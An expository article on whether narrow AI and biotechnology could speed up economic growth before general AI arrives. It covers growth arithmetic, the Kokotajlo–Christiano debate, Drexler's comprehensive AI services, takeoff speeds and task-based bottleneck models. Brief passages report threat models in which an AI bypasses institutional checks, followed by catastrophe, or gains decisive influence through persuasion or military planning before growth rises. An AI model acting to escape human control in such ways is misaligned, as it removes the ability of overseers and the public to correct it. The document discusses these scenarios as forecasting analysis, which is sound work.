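# Narrow AI and Biotechnology as Accelerants of Change Before General AI

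## What narrow AI, biotechnology and acceleration mean

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or reading mammograms. Biotechnology is the deliberate use or alteration of living things and their molecules, in medicine, farming, industry and reproduction. General AI would be able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether narrow AI and biotechnology can speed up economic growth, science and social change before general AI arrives. Some think many narrow tools will add up to faster growth. Others expect general AI to come first, which would make the question moot. Some expect hard-to-automate tasks to hold growth near its old rate, and others think the first large change will come from biology.

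Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A technology can be very useful without accelerating anything, and authors disagree about whether the same system is narrow or general.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the usual example of narrow AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it superhuman at this task because it predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists do. AlphaFold is narrow because it cannot do unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract or planning a delivery route.

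The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines a narrow system as one that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, and a general-purpose system as one that performs a variety of tasks. Large language models are the most familiar general-purpose models. They learn from text of every kind, and people use the same model to translate, write software, summarise papers and answer questions about tax. The report uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, only for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Today's language models therefore count as general-purpose whether or not they count as general AI.

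*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, but GPT-5's results are still instructive. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

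Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score measures the abilities of a mind and does not directly predict automation. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). This definition is more useful for a question about growth, but harder to test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises the more basic objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and is therefore a poor yardstick for generality. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

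There is also no sharp line between narrow and general-purpose systems. The test in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), is whether a model shows "significant generality", which is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the yes-or-no question with a six-step scale. The steps are no ability, a single speciality, a set of closely related tasks, several different domains, most human cognitive domains, and all human cognitive tasks. They put AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016, at the single-speciality step.

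Versions of AlphaFold have been classified as both narrow and general-purpose AI. A table of "levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which appears in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI", beside the chess engine Stockfish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, alongside language models in a table of general-purpose systems, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design short ring-shaped proteins. The two classifications conflict less than they seem to, because AlphaFold 3 does several jobs but all of them concern how molecules fit together. That makes it broad within structural biology but very narrow relative to the whole economy, which is the comparison that matters for growth.

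The distinction between software built for one task and a language model adapted to it matters because success with one is weak evidence about the other. A hospital might read scans with software that does nothing else, or with a language model that engineers have fine-tuned (trained further) for the purpose. The purpose-built software improves only when somebody works on reading scans, whereas the fine-tuned model can also gain from better versions of the underlying model.

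### What biotechnology covers

The standard statistical definition of biotechnology comes from the OECD. According to Eurostat's *Glossary:Biotechnology* (2021), biotechnology applies science and technology to living organisms, and to their parts, products and models, in order to alter living or non-living materials and so produce knowledge, goods and services. Read literally, that includes brewing as well as gene editing. Because the definition also counts knowledge as a product, biotechnology overlaps with narrow AI, as when a laboratory uses AlphaFold's predictions to redesign an enzyme. The OECD's *Revised proposal for the revision of the statistical definitions of biotechnology* calls biotechnology an enabling technology, one used across many industries.

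Biotechnology could speed up change by three routes:

- **Better health and food.** People who are ill less often work more and for longer, and better crops free land and labour for other uses.
- **Better research tools.** Cheap DNA sequencing and gene editing let biologists run experiments that were once too slow or simply impossible.
- **Greater human ability.** Drugs, genetic selection or devices connected to the brain might one day improve memory, learning or reasoning, and so make people better at everything else, research included.

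### Acceleration and level effects

Acceleration means a rise in the rate of change. An economy that grows 2% every year changes greatly over a century, but its growth is not accelerating. If growth rises from 2% to 4% a year and stays there, it has accelerated.

A quantity that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. The doubling time is about 35 years at 2%, 23 years at 3%, and 8 years at 9%. Over a working life of 35 years, income growing at 2% a year doubles, while income growing at 3% increases 2.8-fold and income growing at 9% increases about twentyfold.

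A level effect is a one-time gain in output that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and grows 2% a year. A new tool would have a level effect if it raised output by 10% at once and growth then continued at 2%, but not if it added nothing at first and permanently raised growth to 3%.

| Years after the tool arrives | No tool | One-time gain of 10% | Growth rises to 3% |
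|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
| 40 | 221 | 243 | 326 |

After ten years the two economies are almost the same size. After forty, the one that accelerated is a third larger than the one with the level effect. In practice the two cases are even harder to distinguish than the table suggests, because a new tool spreads slowly. If the 10% gain takes ten years to reach every firm, measured growth is about 3% in each of those years and then drops back to 2%. An economist who has only that decade's figures cannot tell a level effect from an acceleration. Even very high productivity growth over a few years of a new technology is therefore poor evidence of a lasting acceleration.

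How large a rise in growth counts as acceleration is partly a matter of taste. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reserves the term "explosive" for growth of world output above 30% a year, at which output doubles in under three years. A rise to 4% still falls within what Davidson calls the "standard story". Yet most people in a rich country would notice 4% growth, because incomes would double in about 18 years instead of 35.

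### The 150-year benchmark

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Chad Jones puts the growth of average US income per person at 2.0% a year since 1880. At that rate, income rises sixteenfold in 140 years. During that time Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Each changed daily life, and some changed nearly every industry, but none changed the trend growth rate. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, similarly says that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never passed 3% a year.

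This is a demanding benchmark for narrow AI and biotechnology. Antibiotics were biotechnology, and semiconductors made all later computing possible, yet neither changed the 2% growth trend. That doesn't show they contributed little, because, as Jones suggests, growth might have slowed without them. Davidson supports this possibility by pointing out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while growth in income per person has only held steady. The models that explain this well assume that new ideas get harder to find. If so, a tool that doubles every researcher's output once would raise growth only until harder problems offset the gain. To accelerate growth permanently, the tools would have to keep improving faster than the problems get harder. Narrow AI might therefore matter a great deal and still leave the trend at 2%.

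Over a longer span, growth has accelerated. By Davidson's account, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. (The last figure is higher than the American 2% because it includes population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries.) Davidson's preferred explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. The early figures are much less reliable than the recent ones, and a curve fitted to the whole series has world output reaching infinity by 2047, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. Still, the longer record shows that growth rates can change, so 150 years of steady growth don't guarantee that the same rate will continue.

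### Firms and laboratories that people run

The question also covers only change that speeds up within existing organisational forms, meaning firms, laboratories, hospitals, markets and states in which people set the goals, make the decisions and answer for them. In a drug company today, software may suggest ten thousand molecules, but a chemist chooses which to make, an ethics committee approves the trial, and a named executive answers to the regulator if patients are harmed. In a company run by AI, the systems would choose the disease, design and order the experiments, interpret the results and allocate the money, and people would be shareholders or onlookers. Jones illustrates the extreme case with an image from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a "country of geniuses in a data center", with billions of virtual research assistants that run a hundred times faster than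 people.

Many arrangements fall between these extremes. In one, which engineers call "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. This is safe but slow. If the machines speed up enough, human approval may become a weak link, a task that other tasks cannot replace and that limits the whole process.

Whether people or an AI system make the decisions depends on how the organisation uses the system as well as on what the system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure autonomy separately from generality. They rate AlphaGo's autonomy as intermediate, even though it has almost no generality, because it chooses and plays its moves without human oversight. A narrow program that trades shares could act with just as little supervision, while a very capable language model may only answer a manager's questions.

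### Two early statements of the idea

Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) gave the best-known early account of runaway technological change. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that progress would become far more rapid once technology produced greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw AI as only one of the possible routes. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to their computers that together they counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human intellect directly.

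Vinge grouped the networks and the human-computer links under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought them very likely an easier route than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Vinge wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Vinge proposed modest projects, including mixed teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, better decision-support software, and the use of the internet as a joint human and machine tool. Much of this is narrow AI used by people. The essay suggests that such tools would not be enough by themselves, since Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" if superhuman intelligence never followed.

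Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dropped that requirement. Writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects rather than by its resemblance to a human mind: it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky says AI could qualify by outperforming humans in a fairly small number of domains, for instance by speeding up a few highly important areas of science, while remaining limited elsewhere. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) took up the same possibility. The bar is still very high, and Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "fourth industrial revolution".

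Karnofsky's more detailed version of the definition is harder for narrow systems to meet. AI can meet it by doing all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that transforms the world; by doing the tasks behind most jobs or most wages at a similar cost to human workers; or by powering a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that has an equally large effect. Only the last is clearly possible for a narrow system. A tool like AlphaFold, which does one step of a scientist's work, would have to qualify by its results under the looser wording.

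In the same essay, Karnofsky wrote that biology could also be transformative in its own right, by dramatically improving our ability to understand and modify the human body and brain. Karnofsky saw fewer obvious obstacles to AI. In the life sciences, people can often name the hard steps in advance, and slow experiments and regulation cause long delays at some of them. But Karnofsky thought unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress in biology too.

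## Will narrow tools speed up the economy before general AI arrives?

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, asked which technologies other than general AI could bring the world economy's doubling time under eight years. That would require growth of at least 9% a year, about three times the recent rate. Kokotajlo considered cheap solar or fusion power, mining on asteroids and the sea floor, robots, self-driving cars and 3D printing, and judged each important by ordinary standards but not enough to speed up growth that much. Narrow AI seemed the most plausible candidate, but Kokotajlo found it hard to say what it would do. Kokotajlo suspected that narrow AI capable of inventing new products could also invent general AI.

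American growth stayed steady over 200 years even as energy and materials became far cheaper, which added to the doubt that narrow tools would speed up the economy. Excluding the Great Depression, world growth was last below half its present rate in about 1875.

One answer is catch-up growth, which needs no new technology. China grew very fast for about forty years, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. If the rest of the poorer world all did this simultaneously, world output might grow 9% a year for a while. Kokotajlo accepted this but saw nothing that would trigger it, since new methods usually take years or decades to spread. Catch-up growth also ends once countries have caught up. Kokotajlo came to prefer an answer from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

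### Many small improvements

Christiano argued that past accelerations came from many improvements that built on one another, rather than from a single technology, and that the next one will too. He expected computers to take over mental work from people in this century, much as engines took over mechanical work from people and animals in the Industrial Revolution. Engineers then built pumps, looms and locomotives, each for its own kind of work, and did not need a "universal actuator", a machine that can make any movement. Christiano expected mental work to be taken over in the same way, by many pieces of software, each fitted to a particular job.

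Christiano thought narrow tools could plausibly automate almost every task that people now do, though that depends on what counts as general AI. Most of the automation would come from new software, so the software industry would grow a great deal. Machine learning would make that industry more productive, and the industry could then drive growth across the economy even though it is a small part of output today. Cheap solar power and the automation of services, construction and manufacturing would add to that growth.

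Christiano also thought Kokotajlo had underestimated how much growth had already accelerated. The United States is a poor guide because it was growing fast in 1800 as colonists took new land. Christiano instead used income per person in Britain, the leading economy after the Industrial Revolution, and checked it against France.

| Period | Yearly growth per person, Britain | Yearly growth per person, France |
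|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.4% | 2.8% |

In China, growth per person averaged zero from 1800 to 1950, then 3.8% from 1950 to 2000 and 6.9% from 2000 to 2016. British growth more than doubled between the two halves of the nineteenth century and tripled between the two halves of the twentieth. Going from 3% to 9% would be another tripling.

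These figures show that growth in a leading economy can triple without general AI, but they are weaker evidence that it can reach 9%. As Christiano acknowledged, the years from 1900 to 1950 were unusually bad for Britain, and some of the growth after 1950 was probably catch-up. If we skip those years, growth took about a hundred years to rise from 1.0% to 2.4%. Tripling 0.8% also adds only 1.6 percentage points, while tripling 3% adds six.

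### Seventy years of software

Kokotajlo replied that computers have been taking over mental work for about seventy years, while growth has fallen. Anyone who expects software to raise growth has to explain why it hasn't yet. Kokotajlo suggested that the effect may be delayed, since British growth stayed near its old trend for roughly a century after James Watt's steam engine of 1775. Kokotajlo also granted that growth rates have doubled before and might again, but asked what would drive the next doubling.

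In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 conversation, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu agree that American growth held steady at about 2% through a century of automation, even as machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. Clancy explains this with a simple model in which machines take over 1% of the tasks that go into innovation each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. But ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays the same. In this model, software has been helping all along, and growth will rise only if automation speeds up or becomes complete.

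Besiroglu expects the economy to speed up. Earlier machines automated small segments of production, and each one required expensive changes in everything around it. An AI able to do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes. More computing power can also replace some of engineers' ingenuity, and firms can buy computing power much faster than they can train engineers. These arguments answer Clancy well, but they apply mostly to general AI and give little reason to expect the same from narrow tools. A program that only reads scans has to fit into a hospital much as an earlier machine had to fit into a factory.

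To raise economic growth from 3% to 9%, narrow tools would have to take over about 5.5% of the remaining human work every year, on top of the automation that already contributes to the 3%. After eight years they would be doing 36% of the work that people do today, and after twenty years 68%. This calculation assumes that the tools cost almost nothing and that everyone they displace moves at once to the work that remains, so that automating a share *a* of all work multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*).

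The economy could therefore conceivably double once in eight years with narrow tools that do about a third of present work. Two or three such doublings in a row are harder to imagine without general AI, because by then machines would be doing most of what people do. The calculation is also optimistic, since displaced workers do not find new jobs at once. Another participant in the 2020 exchange noted that computers and the internet produced only a small surge in American productivity in the 1990s because firms adopted them gradually.

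### Factories without workers

Another answer to Kokotajlo was fully automated manufacturing, in which machines also build the factories. Its proponent credited the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Such manufacturing would plausibly require advanced AI but not general AI. Goods would become much cheaper, new products would reach the market faster, and the number of factories could grow as fast as existing factories could build new ones.

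Kokotajlo guessed that machines already do more than 90% of the factory jobs that people did fifty years ago, yet growth has not come close to doubling. The proponent answered that the last 10% matters more than the first 90%. If machines do 90% of the work in a factory, each remaining worker produces only ten times as much. Manufacturing is also only part of the economy.

To see how small the effect is, suppose manufacturing employs a fifth of all workers, makes 20 of the economy's 100 units of output, and becomes ten times as productive. If the factories keep all their workers and sell everything they make, manufacturing output rises to 200 and total output to 280, which adds about 2.1% a year to growth over fifty years. But people may want no more goods than before. In that case the factories need only a tenth of their workers, and the rest (18% of the workforce) take jobs elsewhere. Total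 output then rises to 118, which adds only 0.3% a year over the same period. Factory employment has shrunk in rich countries, so the lower figure is probably closer to what happened.

With 99% automation each worker produces a hundred times as much, but with 100% output no longer depends on the number of workers. Growth then depends on how quickly factories can build more factories and on the supply of energy and materials. Because this is a difference in kind, past automation is a poor guide to complete automation.

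Hanson's own version, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, starts from the fact that factories can usually double a stock of physical capital within weeks or months, while the number of workers grows slowly. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If machines could replace the people as well, the economy would follow an AK model, in which output equals *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *A* is the output from each unit of it. Because *A* stays constant as capital grows, doubling the capital doubles the output. If factories produced their own value in new machinery every month, and their owners reinvested all of it, the economy would double every month. Hanson thinks a speed of that order is plausible.

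However, Hanson's version requires substitutes for almost all human workers, and Hanson links their arrival to AI as capable as humans. The version in the 2020 exchange required less automation, since people could still design the products and manage the companies. Kokotajlo doubted that even production could run entirely without people. Some production work requires making new plans from general knowledge of the world and adapting them along the way. Building general AI might be the easiest way to automate so many difficult tasks, and tools good enough to automate the research instead would probably also help people build general AI.

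Forethought's later paper *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth in physical production will take off after AI has taken over mental work, and will proceed more slowly. At first AI would direct human workers, which the paper estimates could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would follow, and could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. Hanson's feedback loop still operates in this account, but it starts too late for narrow AI to speed up the economy before general AI arrives.

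### Services that add up to general AI

Christiano left open how thousands of separate tools would come about. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account. Drexler describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. A translation service might draw on vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. At the end point, which Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services", the collection can do nearly any task, including developing new services, and no single system in it has to resemble a person with goals.

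The driving force is the automation of AI research. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. By 2017 programs could already search for better training settings, learning rules and neural network designs. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time. Even so, faster searches would help people test their ideas sooner.

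People also keep a role later on. Drexler separates basic research on algorithms, which could run fast with little human guidance, from applications, where developers need people to tell them what they want. Translation companies and engineering firms could therefore go on much as before while the technology they bought improved very quickly, which is close to acceleration within existing organisations.

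Drexler expects high-level services to arrive before any AI agent with general abilities, which favours Christiano's view. But the collection of services might itself count as general AI. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" corresponds to "general" in AGI. Kokotajlo had asked a similar question about automated factories: if narrow systems can together do everything, couldn't someone combine them into general AI? Drexler would say yes, and add that nobody needs to build a separate agent to get the benefits.

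The effect on economic growth also depends on the order in which services arrive. If AI research becomes a service early, the others may follow quickly, and the period with only some services could be too short for them to affect growth noticeably. Drexler makes no assumption about the pace or the order.

### Which jobs machines take first

Kokotajlo argued that building general AI requires only some of the jobs in an economy, mainly those of programmers and AI researchers. If machines take over those jobs first, general AI will arrive before most other jobs have their own narrow tools. He thought it would arrive, at the latest, shortly after narrow AI had automated everything, and probably well before then.

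Christiano's comparison with engines fails here. Having many specialised machines does not make it much easier to build a machine that can do any physical work, because the hard part is finding the right design. Design is also the hard part of building general AI, but narrow AI tools are increasingly doing that kind of mental work.

Kokotajlo also expected fairly general systems to suit some work better than narrow ones from the start, just as a pickup truck is better for many jobs than a set of specialised vehicles. If managers, generals and researchers are among the last people machines replace, the economy may already be growing fast by then, but it won't be if machines replace them early.

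Christiano set out his side of this argument in an earlier essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period, which requires growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. These predictions would make the answer to Kokotajlo's question yes, provided that the AI behind the slower doublings falls short of general AI.

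Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would still have a very large effect. He expected years, not months or decades, between AI that could bring 50% growth and AI that could bring 100%. Nuclear weapons were the largest exception he could find to gradual improvement. Kokotajlo later searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by one that took four times as long. The doubling in the three centuries after 1300 came close, but it did not strictly qualify because output had also doubled over the 1,200 years to 1200 before falling.

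In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that almost the same technology must have almost the same effect. He says chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano had already answered this example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers will try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear plants either, yet a small change in design produced a mind that could build them.

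The other half of Yudkowsky's case is that institutions delay the gains from new technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time when regulators take months. A self-driving car adds nothing to output until officials allow it on the road. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass such obstacles, and then expects a catastrophe. One can accept his point about vaccines without expecting a catastrophe, because slow regulation does not imply one.

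*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argued that AI may grow very fast and still be too small to matter in world output until just before it transforms everything. Christiano later replied with an example that narrows the disagreement. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The figures below hold human output fixed at 1.

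| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and a little ordinary growth would take it past double, so this example narrowly fits the slow version. If AI output more than tripled each year, the example would fit the fast version. Either way, there is little warning. Growth first passes 9% in year 4, and a year later AI produces as much as all of humanity.

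AI and people may be worth more together than apart, which would bring the gains forward. For example, AI may be good at short tasks while people are still needed for long ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this difference alone would make the change clearly slow. Factories and computers also take time to build. But AI companies may use most of their AI to improve AI, in which case output elsewhere would rise late. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. In the later exchange he put it at 40–50%, mostly for cases near the boundary between fast and slow.

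Tom Davidson also expects a short interval. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts Davidson's estimate at about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. One reason is that Davidson, like Kokotajlo, expects AI research to be automated before the wider economy. Three years would leave little time for narrow tools to spread through hospitals, building sites and government offices.

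### Influence before output

Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* questions whether economic output is the right thing to watch, because growth speeds up only some time after AI gains the abilities that cause it. People might lose control over the future of AI through effects with shorter delays, for example if AI became very good at persuasion or military planning. Kokotajlo thought this "point of no return" was more likely to come before faster growth than after it.

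The main precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution only began around 1760, and growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. A critic objected that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he chose 1700 because that was when an observer could first have noticed unusual growth, and by then it was too late for the rest of the world to change the outcome.

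Cost might also delay faster growth until after general AI arrives. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government gathers enough computing power to build a system as capable as a person, but running it costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Such a system could change the balance of power long before it was cheap enough to speed up the economy.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that firms could use one generation to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. The two views therefore differ on how long AI takes to get from the laboratory into ordinary use, which can be observed.

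### The record in 2026

By the end of 2026, general-purpose models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and taken over part of AI research, while growth in the large economies stayed near its old trend. This combination is new and is relevant to both sides of the debate, but almost none of it is evidence about narrow AI.

The best figures on AI research are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents (models that write and run software over many steps) finish a research task with no human help, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

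| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and their rate on the longer ones nearly tripled. In March they succeeded at the longer tasks little more than half as often as at the shorter ones, and by October they succeeded three-quarters as often. People's advantage at longer tasks is therefore shrinking, at least for tasks that take up to a working day, which weakens one of Christiano's reasons for expecting a slow change.

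Success also depends on the kind of task. The agents managed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, and that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. At that level of spending, the cost of the expensive system Kokotajlo imagined is no longer absurd, though few firms outside AI would pay that much for one employee's tools.

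AI research could go about 1.9 times as fast if agents did 46% of all the work, nobody had to check it, and researchers moved to the remaining 54%. These figures don't show a speedup that large, because some tasks take weeks, and people still choose the questions and review the answers.

So far, events have followed the order Kokotajlo predicted. AI research is among the first kinds of work that machines have largely taken over, and this happened before any visible rise in world growth. Drexler said in 2019 that automated AI research would be a leading indicator of faster technical progress, and that automation has advanced a long way in 2026. The evidence also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that output would stay on trend, but it fits the view that AI will have only modest economic effects too. Yudkowsky's prediction that catastrophe will follow remains untested. The argument about automated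 factories has the least support, because AI has advanced much further in mathematics and programming than in running factories without people.

Christiano's picture of separate tools for separate jobs looks less accurate than it did in 2020, because one general-purpose model now does many kinds of mental work that might each have needed its own program. But the large gap between 79% and 25% partly supports his picture, since machines are still taking over research task by task.

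*Takeoff speeds* predicts that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one. Neither has happened yet, so the prediction has not failed, but it is becoming hard to reconcile with a very early date for general AI. If general AI brought the first one-year doubling in 2030, the prediction would require output to double over the four years before it, growing by an average of 19% a year, and growth in 2026 was far below that. Christiano's own most likely date for transformative AI was in the 2030s, which leaves more time.

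Part of the remaining disagreement depends on how general AI is defined. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and daily life carried on much as before. If passing that test counts as general AI, then general AI came first and growth has yet to speed up, as Kokotajlo expected. Under the economic definition, general AI must outperform people at most valuable work, and today's models don't. If growth then rose to 9% because businesses adopted these same models widely, Christiano could fairly say that something short of general AI had caused it. Kokotajlo could reply that a system able to do mathematics, programming and a third of everyone's work is too general to count as narrow for this question.

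## The case that hard-to-automate tasks hold growth down

Many economists expect AI to raise growth slowly even if it becomes extremely good at some kinds of work. Almost everything people produce requires many tasks, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet office workers are not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

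Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory is based on this idea of weak links, or bottlenecks. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Weak links are a particular problem for narrow AI, because a narrow tool by definition strengthens one link and leaves the others unchanged.

### Output made from many tasks

The standard model treats national output *Y* as a combination of many tasks:

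*Y* = (Σ αᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y*ᵢ is how much of task *i* the economy performs, αᵢ weights the task's importance, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above one, the economy can produce output without some tasks. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of all the others. If σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as engines and car bodies do.

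When σ is 0.5, the formula works like average speed on a journey. Suppose a driver covers half the distance on a motorway and half on a mountain track, both at 50 km/h. Driving ten times as fast on the motorway would raise the average speed to 91 km/h. If the motorway half took no time, the trip would take half as long and the average would be 100 km/h. Going from a very good tool to a perfect one therefore adds little.

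Within a single task, people and machines can replace each other completely. Firms use whichever is cheaper, and automating a task means switching it from people to machines. Rising wages encourage this as much as better machines do.

### What a free task is worth

Suppose a task accounts for a share *s* of national income, and a new tool makes it free and unlimited. In competitive markets, *s* is also the task's initial share of the sum inside the brackets. With σ below one, the exponent on *Y*ᵢ is negative, so the task's term shrinks to zero as its amount grows without limit, and the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old value. Raising that fraction to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives the ratio of new output to old, (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ−1)).

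That result assumes that the inputs to every other task stay the same, but the people and machines that used to do the task can move to other tasks. If they made up a share *s* of all inputs and are equally good at other work, every remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many inputs as before. This raises output by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*), to (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)) times its original level.

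Software, for example, makes up about 2% of American GDP, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by 2.0% (a factor of 1/0.98) if the programmers and machines that had produced it then sat idle. If they moved to other work, the gain would be 4.1% (a factor of 1/0.98²). Either gain would happen only once and would equal one or two years of ordinary growth.

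| Task that becomes free | σ | Gain if freed inputs stay idle | Gain if freed inputs move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| | 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| Cognitive labour (a third of income) | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The earlier estimate, that narrow tools would have to automate 5.5% of the remaining human work each year to raise growth from 3% to 9%, used the factor 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of work automated. This is equivalent to setting σ to zero and assuming that all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, the required rate falls to about 2.8% a year, because people can also make some use of the extra output from automated tasks. Fast growth is therefore possible despite weak links, but it depends on how quickly tools take over further tasks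 and whether displaced people find other useful work.

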